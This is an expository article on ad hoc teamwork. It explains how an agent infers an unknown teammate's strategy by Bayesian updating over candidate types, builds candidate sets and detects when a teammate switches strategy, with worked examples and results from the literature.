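# Inferring an unknown teammate's strategy during play: approximate Bayesian updating and detection of strategy changes

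## The problem of joining a teammate whose strategy is unknown

Ad hoc teamwork is cooperation between agents that never trained together or agreed on a plan beforehand. An agent in this position, called the ad hoc agent, can often learn about its teammate only from the teammate's actions. It has to infer the teammate's strategy from those actions, choose actions that fit that strategy, and notice if the strategy changes during the task. The usual method assigns a probability to each of several candidate strategies and updates these probabilities after every observation.

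Not knowing a teammate's target can make a team fail, as a hunting game in *Ad Hoc Teamwork with Behavior Switching Agents* (Ravula, Alkoby and Stone, 2019) shows. Two predators share a square grid with several prey that never move. At each step, a predator moves one cell, stays put or captures an adjacent prey. Once it captures a prey, it is locked onto that prey for the rest of the game. The pair succeeds only if both predators capture the same prey before time runs out. One predator has a target from the start, but the other, the ad hoc agent, does not know which prey it is. If the ad hoc agent guesses wrong, the two can end up locked onto different prey and can no longer succeed.

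The teammate's movements reveal its target only slowly. At each step it computes a path to its prey, puts a weight of 0.9 on the next move along that path and spreads 0.1 over the other moves. A softmax function then turns the weights into probabilities that are closer to equal. With five moves open, the planned move has a probability of only about 0.59. So roughly two moves in five are unrelated to the target, and even a planned move may reveal little, since a step to the left can lead toward two prey at once.

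### Types, beliefs and best responses

A policy is a rule that gives a probability for each action in each situation. A type is one complete policy that a teammate might follow, and in the hunting game there is one type per prey. Because a type covers situations that have not come up yet, an agent that has identified its teammate's type can plan for them, which it could not do by counting the teammate's past actions. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) treats a type as a black-box program that takes in the history of the interaction and returns action probabilities. Under this definition, a program that learns, or that reacts to what the ad hoc agent did ten steps ago, still counts as one type.

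The candidate set is the finite list of types that the ad hoc agent considers possible. The prior is the probability it assigns to each type before it has seen anything. When the teammate acts, the likelihood of each type is the probability of that action under that type. In the hunting game, if the teammate steps north, the likelihood is about 0.59 for a type whose planned move was north and about 0.10 for a type with a different planned move. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the likelihoods to produce the belief, which is the current probability of each type.

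A best response is the ad hoc agent's best policy when its teammate has a particular type. The payoff table below comes from *Teaching and Leading an Ad Hoc Teammate* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2013). The teammate picks a row, the ad hoc agent picks a column, and the team receives the payoff in that cell.

| Teammate's action | Ad hoc agent plays a0 | Ad hoc agent plays a1 | Ad hoc agent plays a2 |
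|---|---|---|---|
| **b0** | 25 | 10 | 0 |
| **b1** | 1 | 30 | 33 |
| **b2** | 0 | 10 | 40 |

The best response to a teammate that always plays b0 is a0, for a payoff of 25. The best response to one that always plays b1 or always plays b2 is a2, for a payoff of 33 or 40 respectively. An ad hoc agent therefore needs to distinguish between types only when their best responses differ. It loses nothing by mistaking a b1 player for a b2 player, but if it mistakes a b0 player for a b2 player, it plays a2 and gets 0 instead of 25.

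### The interaction, step by step

The formal model is the stochastic Bayesian game. *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2015) combines two older kinds of game, stochastic games, which have a changing state, and Bayesian games, which have hidden types. With a single teammate of type $\theta$, the model is defined as follows.

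1. At time $t$ the game is in state $s_t$. Both agents can see the history $H_t$, which holds every state and every action so far.
2. The teammate takes action $a$ with probability $\pi(a \mid H_t, \theta)$. At the same moment the ad hoc agent chooses its own action.
3. The game moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$, with probabilities that depend on $s_t$ and on both actions, and pays out. The ad hoc agent sees the new state and what the teammate did.
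4. The cycle repeats until the game reaches a final state, such as a caught prey.

The ad hoc agent knows the possible states and actions, the payoffs and the rules by which the state changes. It does not know $\theta$, and no step of the game ever reveals it. In its place the agent keeps the belief

$$b_t(\theta) = \Pr(\theta \mid H_t) \quad \text{for each } \theta \text{ in the candidate set } \Theta,$$

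with $b_0$ as the prior.

The model allows each player its own payoffs, so it fits rivals as well as partners. Teamwork adds restrictions. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) requires a common objective, though a teammate may have private goals that do not conflict with it. Under its definition, the ad hoc agent may influence what its teammate does but cannot change the teammate's policy, however poor.

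### Where the idea came from

Harsanyi (1967) introduced types to game theory in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* to solve a different problem. The paper considers two firms that compete on price, neither of which knows the other's costs. The first firm's best choice depends on what it expects the second firm's costs to be, on what it thinks the second firm expects about the first firm's costs, and so on without end. Harsanyi avoided this regress by treating each player as a random draw from a population of possible types. Each player knows its own type, and every player knows the probabilities of the draw. One joint probability distribution then replaces the infinite chain of expectations.

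The assumption that all players know the distribution of types was the controversial part of Harsanyi's model at the time, according to Albrecht and colleagues, who learned this from the game theorist Reinhard Selten. It is plainly too strong for an agent that meets a stranger, because the agent hasn't been told how common each type is. Type-based ad hoc teamwork keeps Harsanyi's types but drops this assumption, so a designer or a learning procedure has to guess both the list of types and the prior.

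Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) named this teamwork problem and set its research agenda in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*. Their opening example is a cyclist who falls and is badly hurt in a park abroad. Several passers-by rush over, all wanting to help, but none knows who has a phone, who has had first-aid training or who speaks which language. They challenged researchers to build a single agent that could cooperate well with teammates it had never met, on tasks to which each of them could contribute. They pictured an agent with a toolbox, holding one tool for each class of teammate, and a method for telling which class it currently faces. This version of the problem is close to Harsanyi's, because the teammate has a hidden type and the agent has a prepared response to each type.

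Albrecht and Ramamoorthy made the connection explicit in 2013 with their algorithm Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination, or HBA. The second name refers to Richard Bellman's principle for planning ahead, under which the value of an action is its immediate payoff plus the value of the best play that follows. In HBA, a designer supplies the types. The agent keeps a belief over them and picks the action with the highest expected long-run payoff, averaged over the types in proportion to the belief. At a science exhibition in 2012, 427 visitors played 20 rounds of either Prisoner's Dilemma or Rock-Paper-Scissors against HBA or a learning algorithm. With a small set of hand-written types, HBA achieved higher joint payoffs than the learning algorithm in Prisoner's Dilemma and won significantly more often in Rock-Paper-Scissors. Because Rock-Paper-Scissors is a game of pure conflict, the second result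 is evidence that the agent could predict people's play, but not that it could cooperate with them.

Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues later built PLASTIC, a framework that uses experience with past teammates to work with new ones. Mirsky and colleagues judged that by 2022 the dominant way to identify a teammate's type was a Bayesian update over a list of possible types.

The problem also arises between language models. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave pairs of models a 6×6 maze, hid about half of the cells from each partner, and let them agree on a route through conversation in any format. Most of the 32 models tested could at least partly solve such mazes alone, but virtually all did measurably worse when paired with a copy of themselves. In one failed dialogue between two copies of Grok 3, one gave coordinates as row and column and the other read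 them as column and row. Such an unstated convention is effectively a type, and even two copies of one model can follow different ones.

Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, apply the type-based construction directly to language-model agents in kitchen tasks based on the video game Overcooked. The agent cannot observe its partner's current skill, so it keeps a belief over a fixed library of skills. They focus on a failure that can occur after inference, when the agent correctly estimates which skill its partner has switched to but continues with a plan it chose under the old estimate.

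### What the basic method takes for granted

The simplest form of the method assumes that the teammate's true type is in the candidate set, that this type never changes, that the teammate's actions are visible, and that the teammate does not learn. Any of these assumptions can fail in practice.

If the true type is missing from the candidate set, an agent can become almost certain of a wrong type, because Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the listed types. How much this hurts depends on how wrong the type is, and a type that is close to the true one can be good enough. In one experiment by Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, three players gathered food on a 10×10 grid, and HBA had four hand-written types with unlimited sight. Its teammates could see only part of the grid, and some of them ran learning algorithms, so no listed type was exactly right. HBA still earned more than twice as much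 per step as the three learning algorithms they compared it with.

When a teammate changes type, a belief carried forward from the start of the task contains outdated evidence, and Ravula and colleagues point out that it often takes many steps to reflect the new type. In the hunting game, that delay could be long enough for the agent to lock onto the wrong prey. Albrecht and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which a teammate switches at random between a type that always plays A and a type that always plays B. Once both actions have occurred, the likelihood of each type is permanently zero, because each type rules out one of the actions, and the belief is undefined. Recent work often drops the assumption that types are fixed. *Belief Dynamics for Detecting Behavioral Shifts in Safe Collaborative Manipulation* (2026), for instance, deals with a robot that shares a workspace with another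 agent whose type can switch once, at an unknown time.

If the agent cannot see its teammate's action, it cannot evaluate the likelihood $\pi(a \mid H_t, \theta)$ on which the update depends, and it has to infer what probably happened from whatever traces it can see. Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues (2025) note in *RecBayes* that most earlier methods needed the full state, the teammates' actions or both at some stage, and that real deployments may provide neither. Even when the action is visible, its probability depends on what the teammate could see. Ravula and colleagues assume that the ad hoc agent has all the information relevant to its teammate's decisions. Goel and colleagues cannot assume this, so they use the ad hoc agent's own observations in place of the partner's.

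A teammate that learns is hard to identify because the ad hoc agent's own actions change the teammate's behaviour. In the payoff table above, suppose the two agents have been playing a0 and b0, for 25 a step, and the teammate always chooses its best reply to the ad hoc agent's last action. An ad hoc agent that takes it for a fixed b0 player will answer with a0, see b0 again, and find its belief confirmed at every step. Stone and colleagues show that it would do better to play a1 once and then stay with a2. The payoffs would be 10, then 33, then 40 on every later step, and by the third step the team's total would be higher than if it had stayed with a0 and b0. Passive observation could not have revealed this, because the teammate's actions had been exactly those of a fixed b0 player.

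The model can include a teammate that learns. A learning rule is also a program that maps histories to action probabilities, so a designer who anticipates it can add it to the list of types. The assumption that the teammate does not learn is there because the candidate types in simple applications are fixed rules, and because a best response to a learner has to account for how each action will affect what it learns.

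### The running example

Two prey sit still, one north of the teammate and one south of it. At each step the teammate moves one cell north or south, and the ad hoc agent sees the move. A teammate of type North pursues the northern prey, and one of type South pursues the southern prey. Each type moves toward its own prey with probability 0.7 and in the opposite direction with probability 0.3. The ad hoc agent has no reason to favour either type, so its prior is 50/50.

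| Type | Moves north | Moves south | Prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| South | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

All four assumptions hold in this version. The example is also simpler than the hunting game because the probabilities do not depend on where the teammate stands, so a move north has the same likelihoods at every step. Catching either prey takes both hunters, so the best response is to head for the northern prey if the teammate plays North and the southern prey if the teammate plays South.

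## Preparing candidate strategies and checking that one fits

An ad hoc agent can recognise only the strategies in its candidate set, so a designer has to assemble that set before the task begins. A larger set covers more teammates, but the agent must compute every strategy's prediction at every step. Albrecht and colleagues therefore recommend small sets that still cover a wide range of behaviour. The strategies can come from a person's knowledge of the task, records of past teammates, partners trained in simulation, or written descriptions that a language model compares with the teammate's actions.

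### Types written by hand

Writing types by hand requires no data, and the designer can build in whatever they know about the task. Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues did this in *Making Friends on the Fly* for a game in which four predators must surround one prey. Their greedy predator heads for the nearest free cell beside the prey and ignores its teammates. Their teammate-aware predator lets whichever predator is farthest from the prey have the closest cell. The other two types act partly at random. One sometimes takes a longer route to the greedy predator's destination, and the other picks a new destination near the prey at every step, so it closes in slowly.

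The researchers chose these four types to differ from one another, but admitted that the set might be biased because the people who wrote it had ad hoc teamwork in mind. They wrote no types for simulated robot soccer because they could not say what a representative set of soccer strategies would look like.

A program can also generate types from the rules of a game. Albrecht and colleagues did this for 78 small two-player games, for instance by evolving decision trees and neural networks that play them. This requires no expert or records, but the resulting types may not resemble the teammates an agent will meet.

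### Types learned from past teammates

The use of teammate types learned from experience began with an experiment on PLASTIC, a framework by Barrett and colleagues. In its predator-prey task, predators move on a 20×20 grid whose edges wrap around, and they catch a randomly moving prey by occupying all four cells next to it. The prey then reappears somewhere else. The score is the number of captures in 500 steps, averaged over 1,000 trials. The ad hoc agent replaces one member of an existing team. The baseline agent copies the member it replaces, so its score is that of the original team.

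An agent that imitates a poor strategy to fit in loses most of what a good teammate could contribute. When the agent knew its teammates' exact type and they sometimes took the longer route, it made 15.07 captures by planning a best response and 6.12 by copying them. With teammates that kept changing destination, it made 14.47 by planning and 2.60 by copying.

The harder test used teams written by students in a workshop on agent design. The students had to program four predators that caught the prey as quickly as possible, and nobody mentioned ad hoc teamwork to them. The researchers kept 29 of the 31 teams, leaving out one that never caught the prey and one that took too long to compute its moves. The agent's candidate set contained only the researchers' four hand-written types, none of which matched the student teams, but it still made 13.36 captures against 9.97 for copying.

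The agent achieved that gain of a third with hand-written types that predicted the students' programs badly. Barrett and colleagues scored the agent's knowledge of its teammates on a scale where 1 means perfect prediction of their action probabilities and 0 means no better than giving every action the same probability. The hand-written types scored 0.098 on the student teams. Planning with a rough idea of how predators move was apparently enough to beat copying.

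Learned types scored about 0.30. The agent watched each student team for 50,000 steps, and a standard algorithm then built one decision tree per team. A decision tree predicts an action by working through a series of questions, in this case about the positions of the prey and the other predators, which cells around the prey were occupied, and the teammate's last two moves. The trees were learned before play. During play the agent updated only its belief over them, using a rule that penalizes wrong predictions less than Bayes' rule does.

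To imitate a meeting with strangers, the researchers then removed the tree of whichever team the agent was about to join, leaving it the other 28. The agent still outscored copying. It did somewhat better with all 29 trees, better still with only the correct tree, and best with the teammates' actual program. All these differences were statistically significant. But removing the team's own tree lowered the knowledge score only from 0.301 to 0.280, which suggests that the students' programs had much in common.

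Barrett and colleagues saw the same problem and tested the 29 trees on 12 teams from the previous year's workshop. The agent again scored far higher than copying did, which is good evidence that learned types carry over to new teammates from a similar source. The result is weaker evidence about teammates built for other purposes, because both workshops had the same teacher and task.

Sometimes an agent can watch its new team briefly before joining. Barrett and colleagues gave their agent 100 steps of observation, which they combined with the records of the 28 past teams. Their algorithm, TwoStageTransfer, first estimates how heavily to weight each past team's data when predicting the new team. It then adds the data sets one at a time, starting with the most heavily weighted, and readjusts the weight each time. It outperformed three other algorithms for reusing old data. Adding the new tree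 to the 28 old ones also gave significantly more captures than using the old ones alone. A tree based on 1,000 steps of the new team did significantly better than one based on 100, but 100 steps were not significantly better than 10, and 10,000 were not significantly better than 1,000.

In robot soccer, planning with an imperfect model of the game was too unreliable, so Barrett and colleagues trained a response to each past team in advance. The agent then only had to work out which past team its new teammates most resembled and play the stored response. Nearly all the computation happens before the task, but the agent needs a new response whenever its model of a teammate changes.

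### Clusters of trained partners

Storing one response per partner takes a lot of memory when there are many partners. A single response trained with all of them avoids this, but it tends to settle on one compromise that it plays with everybody. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* with a signalling game. One player sees a number from 1 to 4 and signals it with one of four letters, and the other must guess the number. Each trained pair invents its own code, so no single way of reading the letters suits everyone. As the number of training partners grew, the single response adapted less well to new ones.

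Their method, TBS, groups partners and trains one response per group. Two pairs of agents, A and B, belong together if their members can swap partners without much loss:

$$s(A,B) = \frac{J(A_1,B_2) + J(B_1,A_2)}{J(A_1,A_2) + J(B_1,B_2)}$$

Here $J$ is the average score of a team, and the subscripts mark the two members of each pair. If both original pairs score 200 and the two mixed teams score 170 and 150, the similarity is 320/400, or 0.8. A clustering algorithm then chooses the number of groups and assigns each partner to one. Two partners that move differently but work equally well with the same people can share a group, since one response should suit both. TALENTS, a system described later, also gets its types by clustering.

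During play, TBS assigns a new partner to a group using neural networks that predict the partner's next intention, such as picking up an onion, from a list of 44. One network is trained on all the partners, and each of the others on a single group. At each step, the agent measures how far each group network's predictions are from the general network's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. It adds up these differences over time and plays the response for the group with the smallest total. "Theory of mind" refers to this prediction of intentions.

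Ni and colleagues tested TBS in seven Overcooked kitchens with ten partners it had not trained with. It matched or beat the single response in six kitchens when the agents could see everything, and in all seven when they could see only part of the kitchen. Removing either the clustering or the selection step lowered the score. In the hardest kitchen, TBS improved more than the single response as the training pool grew from 5 to 75 partners. The test partners were trained in the same way as the pool, with randomly altered rewards, so these results do not show how TBS would do with people. TBS always chooses one of its groups, even when a partner resembles none of them.

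### Written descriptions matched by a language model

A Bayesian update needs a probability for every action under every type, which may be hard to supply. Wallace, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *RECOLLAB*, replaced these probabilities with descriptions in words. They trained five types of Overcooked partner by rewarding different things, such as putting onions in pots or picking up plates. From recorded episodes, they calculated statistics on each type's typical behavior in the first 20 steps, such as how long it stands near the plates, and kept those that best distinguished the types. In a new episode, a program turns the partner's first 20 steps into a similar description. GPT-5 picks the type whose description matches best, and the agent plays the trained response to that type for the rest of the 400-step episode.

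The simpler version, CoLLAB, gives the model only these descriptions. ReCollab adds the five most similar past episodes, each with its correct label. The table gives the share of partners identified correctly, followed by the average score.

| Method | Cramped Room | Asymmetric Advantage | Coordination Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the default response | – / 45.6 | – / 189.6 | – / 44.0 |
| PLASTIC with hand-written likelihoods | 0.81 / 119.2 | 0.69 / 200.8 | 0.58 / 133.6 |
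| Logistic regression | 0.96 / 129.6 | 0.69 / 200.8 | 0.81 / 140.0 |
| CoLLAB | 0.66 / 103.2 | 0.39 / 149.6 | 0.35 / 66.4 |
| ReCollab | 0.92 / 120.8 | 0.77 / 181.6 | 0.96 / 146.4 |
| Correct type known from the start | – / 188.0 | – / 272.0 | – / 188.0 |

The labelled examples made most of the difference: without them, the language model did worse than PLASTIC in every kitchen. Logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, used the same behavioural statistics and scored higher than ReCollab in two of the three kitchens. In Asymmetric Advantage, ReCollab identified the most partners correctly but scored lower than an agent that never adapted. Each result comes from only five random seeds, and standard deviations often exceed 15 points, so the smaller gaps in score are weak evidence of a real difference.

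The case for the language model is weak when labelled episodes are available, because a simple classifier can use them just as well. Written descriptions could be more useful for a type that people can describe but have not recorded. Wallace and colleagues did not test this, since all their descriptions came from recorded episodes.

In Coordination Ring, accuracy was close to chance after 5 observed steps and nearly perfect after 20. But observing for longer lowered the score, partly because the agent spent more of the episode playing a response that might not suit its partner.

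### Why a confident belief can be wrong

The running example shows how wrong a belief can be when no type fits. Suppose the teammate wanders instead of hunting, moving north or south with equal probability, and happens to move north 55 times and south 45 times. Each move north multiplies the odds of type North by 0.7/0.3, and each move south divides them by the same amount. The ten extra moves north make the odds $(7/3)^{10}$, or about 4,800 to 1, so the agent is more than 99.9% sure that its teammate is pursuing the northern prey.

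Type North itself fits poorly, though. A teammate of that type should move north about 70 times in 100, and the chance of 55 or fewer is only about 0.1%. The belief in type North is high only because type South fits even worse, which is why Albrecht and colleagues write that beliefs "are no measure of truth".

*Learning to Distinguish Between Belief and Truth* (Albrecht, 2016) gives an example showing that more data may not help. A person plays rock, paper, scissors in a repeating cycle. An agent that assumes fixed probabilities learns that each action has a probability of one third, which matches how often the person plays it. The agent then expects to win nothing, and wins nothing, although an agent that recognised the cycle could win every round.

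### Testing a type during play

In *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy proposed a statistical test that evaluates a single type without comparing it with others. Established methods for checking a model against data usually assume that the observations are independent and all follow the same distribution. An agent's actions do not meet this assumption, because each one can depend on everything that happened before it. The test therefore simulates the actions the type would have produced and checks whether the agent's real actions stand out from them.

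1. The ad hoc agent records each action of its teammate, which builds up the real sequence $\mathbf{a}$.
2. At each step it also draws an action at random from the type's probabilities for that moment. These draws form a comparison sequence $\hat{\mathbf{a}}$.
3. It draws $N$ further sequences in the same way, usually 50.
4. One or more score functions $z_k$ measure how well a sequence agrees with the type. The simplest divides the probability that the type gave to each action by the highest probability it gave to any action at that step, and averages the results.
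5. The agent calculates the difference in score between the real and the comparison sequence, averaged over all steps so far:

$$T(\mathbf{a},\hat{\mathbf{a}}) = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{\tau=1}^{t}\sum_{k} w_k\left[z_k(\mathbf{a}^{\tau}) - z_k(\hat{\mathbf{a}}^{\tau})\right]$$

Here $\mathbf{a}^{\tau}$ is the sequence up to step $\tau$, and $w_k$ is the weight of each score function.

6. It calculates the same quantity for each of the $N$ simulated sequences. This shows how large a difference chance alone would produce if the type were correct. The agent fits a curve to these values, using a skewed version of the normal distribution because the values are often lopsided early on.
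7. It divides the height of the curve at the real value by the height of its peak. The result serves as an approximate p-value, and the agent rejects the type if it falls below 0.01.

For type North in the running example, a move north scores 1 under the simplest score function and a move south scores 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. A real North teammate would average about 0.83. The wanderer's 55 moves north and 45 moves south average 0.74 under type North and 0.69 under type South. Both averages are below the 0.83 expected of a correct type, and a long enough sequence of moves would show that both types are wrong. The agent can also test its whole belief at once by treating the belief-weighted average of the types' predictions as a single type.

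After a rejection, the agent can look for better types or fall back on a safe policy. In the payoff table of the previous section, a1 is the safe choice because its payoff is at least 10 whatever the teammate does, whereas a0 and a2 can each yield 0.

### How accurate the test is

Albrecht and colleagues first tried the test on teammates whose action probabilities changed at random from step to step. They ran 1,000 interactions of 10,000 steps, and the agent tested the correct type in half of them and a wrong type in the rest. The test was often right at close to 100% of steps, whether the teammate had 2, 10 or 20 actions to choose from. Even with ten simulated sequences, accuracy averaged 90%. Using 50 sequences instead of 10 raised it by as much as ten percentage points, but increasing the number to 100 added almost nothing. One update took less than 10 milliseconds, including the fitting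 of the curve.

One score function compared how often each action occurred with the type's average prediction. Used alone, it failed to detect wrong types, because all of these random teammates used every action about equally often in the long run. Adding a score calculated separately for each step corrected this, though with one such score the test needed far more evidence when there were many actions.

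The test did worse with teammates that reacted to the ad hoc agent. It still usually accepted the correct type, but it often failed to reject a wrong one. The test uses only situations that the ad hoc agent's own actions bring about, so it can't detect a wrong type that differs from the true one only in its reply to a move the agent never makes. Accuracy improved markedly when the agent acted at random, especially for teammates controlled by decision trees. It stayed fairly low for those controlled by neural networks, partly because two different networks often had almost the same action probabilities. Confusing such networks would rarely hurt the team's performance, but acting at random to tell them apart could hurt it a lot.

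The test also assumes that the ad hoc agent can see all the information its teammate acts on, which Albrecht and Ramamoorthy name as a problem for robots with noisy sensors. The designer must supply the score functions, and nobody knows whether a perfect score function exists for the general case. The published accuracy is an average over steps, so an agent that permanently discards a type the first time the test rejects it will discard correct types more often than that figure suggests.

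A rejection also shows only that a type is wrong, and a wrong type can still be useful. The four hand-written predators that earned 13.36 captures would probably all have failed a long enough test. Albrecht lists this as an open problem, since an agent should consider how useful its model is as well as whether it is correct.

### Completing a task with the wrong types

Albrecht and colleagues also worked out when an agent can finish its task even though the types it considers for its teammates are wrong. They compared it with an ideal agent that always knows its teammates' true types. Both agents aim only to reach a final state, such as one in which the prey is caught.

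Some candidate sets are called critical, meaning that the agent gets stuck in a set of situations where it believes its actions will complete the task, but different actions are needed. Suppose the task is to choose the same action as the teammate, who alternates left, right, left, right. If the only candidate predicts right, left, right, left, the agent picks the opposite side every time and never succeeds. Suppose instead there are two candidates, one that always goes right and one that repeats left, right, right. Both are wrong about half the time, but both predict right on the second move, so the agent succeeds on that move.

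Three guarantees hold for sets that are not critical, under increasingly strict conditions. A fourth guarantee has a separate condition, which already rules out critical sets.

| What the agent shares with the ideal agent | Sufficient condition |
|---|---|
| Some chance of finishing | It chooses only actions that could really lead to completion |
| Certainty of finishing | It enters only states that the ideal agent might also enter |
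| The same probability of finishing | It chooses only actions that the ideal agent might also choose |
| The same probability of finishing within any given number of steps | The two agents' interactions are probabilistically bisimilar |

Two interactions are probabilistically bisimilar if one can group their states so that both interactions move between the groups with the same probabilities. The third guarantee holds exactly only if the agents do not prefer to finish sooner. Standard software can check for bisimilarity only if it has the true types, so a designer can use these results to check a candidate set against known teammates but not unknown ones.

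The analysis also suggests, as a practical precaution, including in the candidate set a model that learns the teammate's behaviour during the task. As the model improves, the belief shifts towards it, and a critical set eventually stops being critical. In the left-right example, such a model would learn the alternation, and the agent would start to match it.

### Telling a poor fit from a switch

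A teammate that matches no type and a teammate that has changed type both produce surprising actions, but in different patterns over time. The table shows the average log probability that each type in the running example assigns to the teammate's moves. Values closer to zero mean better predictions.

| What the teammate does | Type North | Type South |
|---|---|---|
| Plays North | −0.61 | −0.95 |
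| Has switched to South | −0.95 | −0.61 |
| Wanders, each direction 50% | −0.78 | −0.78 |

When the teammate switches strategies, the type that had predicted well gets worse and another starts to predict better. The agent should then keep its types but give less weight to old evidence. With the wanderer, both types are mediocre predictors from the beginning and neither improves. Discarding old evidence doesn't help in this case, because the same types will go on predicting badly, so the agent needs new types or a safe policy.

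Telling a correct type from one facing the wanderer takes time. Over 20 steps, the correct type's average varies by about 0.09 by chance, and its expected value is only 0.17 better than the other's. A teammate can also switch to a strategy outside the candidate set, so one type predicts well at first and afterwards none does. The test of Albrecht and colleagues does not separate these cases, because it averages over the whole history. It will eventually reject a type that was correct before the switch, but a long period of good predictions delays the rejection.

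### Estimating what a partner can do

A type describes how a teammate behaves in one task, so an agent that moves to another task with the same partner may have to start again. In *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026) instead estimate the partner's capabilities, which are yes-or-no properties such as whether the partner can pick things up in the kitchen. Any action that needs a missing capability fails and leaves the situation unchanged. With 20 capabilities there are more than a million possible partners, too many to list as types.

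CE-CM learns from each completed task by drawing 500 possible sets of capabilities at random, planning how the team would do the task under each one, and keeping the sets whose plan is close enough to what happened. The estimated probability of a capability is the share of the kept sets that include it. This procedure, called approximate Bayesian computation, avoids calculating a likelihood, which would take too much computation. If it keeps almost none of the sets, the fit is poor and something in its assumptions is wrong.

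In a simulated household with 20 capabilities, the estimates were almost free of errors within five tasks. The share of the agent's actions that its partner had to correct fell from about 75% to below 30% for a capable partner and below 5% for a very limited one. In Overcooked, the estimates also improved and the agent gave its partner fewer impossible jobs, but the corrections hardly decreased for two of the three kinds of partner. Several plans were equally good there, and knowing what a partner can do does not show which plan it will choose.

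People were even harder to model. Tisnikar and colleagues recorded 15 participants playing 15 episodes each, with some actions forbidden. CE-CM usually kept fewer than 10 of its sets of capabilities per task, because people rarely did what the planner expected. An extended version compares a person's actions with up to 50 plans for each set and keeps the set if any plan comes close. This lowered the share of wrongly estimated capabilities from 0.49 to 0.29, 0.75 to 0.39 and 0.46 to 0.27 for the three kinds of partner. But the first and third kinds each lacked three of the ten capabilities, so assuming that these partners could do everything would have given an error of 0.30, which is only slightly higher.

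## Updating the belief after each observed action

With its candidate set ready, the ad hoc agent can start learning from its teammate's moves. After each move it multiplies its belief in every type by that type's likelihood and rescales the results so that they add up to one. This is Bayes' rule:

$$b_{t+1}(\theta) = \frac{\pi(a_t \mid H_t, \theta)\, b_t(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta' \in \Theta} \pi(a_t \mid H_t, \theta')\, b_t(\theta')}$$

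Suppose the first move in the running example is north. Multiplying each belief by the probability of that move gives 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 for type North and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for type South. Dividing both by their sum gives updated beliefs of 0.7 and 0.3. A second move north would raise the belief in type North to 0.84, and a move south instead would return it to 0.5.

The same move changes the belief by different amounts at different times: the first move north added 0.20 and the second only 0.14. The log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between two beliefs, are easier to follow because each move simply adds to them or subtracts from them:

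$$\ln\frac{b_{t+1}(\text{North})}{b_{t+1}(\text{South})} = \ln\frac{b_t(\text{North})}{b_t(\text{South})} + \ln\frac{\pi(a_t \mid H_t, \text{North})}{\pi(a_t \mid H_t, \text{South})}$$

Here a move north adds ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.847 to the log-odds, and a move south subtracts the same amount. With a 50/50 prior, the belief therefore depends only on the net lead (moves north minus moves south), not on the order of the moves.

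| Net lead of north moves | Log-odds | Belief in type North |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.85 | 70% |
| 2 | 1.69 | 84% |
| 3 | 2.54 | 93% |
| 4 | 3.39 | 97% |
| 5 | 4.24 | 99% |

Another reason programs often use logarithms is that a product of several hundred small probabilities can become so tiny that the computer rounds it to zero.

### How many moves identification takes

If the teammate really is of type North, seven moves in ten raise the log-odds by 0.847 and three in ten lower them by as much. The average change is 0.7 × 0.847 − 0.3 × 0.847 = 0.339. This is the information per step, and for any true type $\theta^*$ and rival $\theta$ it equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their action probabilities:

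$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid \theta^*) \ln \frac{\pi(a \mid \theta^*)}{\pi(a \mid \theta)}$$

A belief of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, or log-odds of 2.94. A net lead of three moves falls just short of this, so the agent needs a lead of four. The lead grows by an average of 0.4 per step, so reaching four takes 10 steps on average. But in 24% of runs the teammate moves north four times in a row and the agent reaches 95% by step 4, while about one run in thirteen takes more than 20 steps. If the agent commits to a prey as soon as its belief in either type passes 95%, it will choose the wrong one in 3.3% of runs, as expected from its belief of 96.7% at that moment.

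Similar types take much longer to tell apart. If the two types moved toward their own prey with probability 0.55 instead of 0.7, the information per step would drop to 0.02, and reaching a 95% belief would take 150 steps on average. The information per step can also vary with the situation. In the hunting game of Ravula and colleagues, a step yields about 0.87 when moving toward each of two prey requires a different move, and nothing when the same move leads toward both.

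Adding candidates causes a smaller delay. The true type has to outweigh all its rivals combined, so if each rival loses 0.339 nats per step, doubling their number adds about ln 2 / 0.339, or two steps. Going from 10 candidates to 20 therefore delays the agent about as much as going from 20 to 40. The estimate is somewhat too low for long lists, since a few of the many rivals will fit the moves by luck.

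An agent may learn to predict its teammate correctly without ever identifying the teammate's type. Albrecht and colleagues extend a 1993 theorem by Kalai and Lehrer to show that the agent will eventually predict its teammate's future play correctly, provided the type never changes, is in the candidate set and has a prior above zero. In their example, a teammate cooperates for as long as the ad hoc agent does. Once the agent defects, the teammate may begin to defect forever, with probability 0.1 under one type and 0.5 under the other. If it does so at once, and the types had equal priors, the odds become 5 to 1 and stay there, because the teammate then behaves the same way under both types. The agent remains about 83% sure of the type but predicts every later move correctly.

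### A single impossible action

Exact updating can permanently rule out a type after one action if the type gives that action a probability of zero. Suppose the candidate set contains a type Always North, which never moves south. One move south reduces the belief in it to zero. The belief stays there even if the move was an accident and the teammate goes north for the next thousand steps, because zero times any likelihood is zero. Barrett and colleagues point out that this can eliminate a good model after a single mistake and leave in place a poor one that predicts almost at random.

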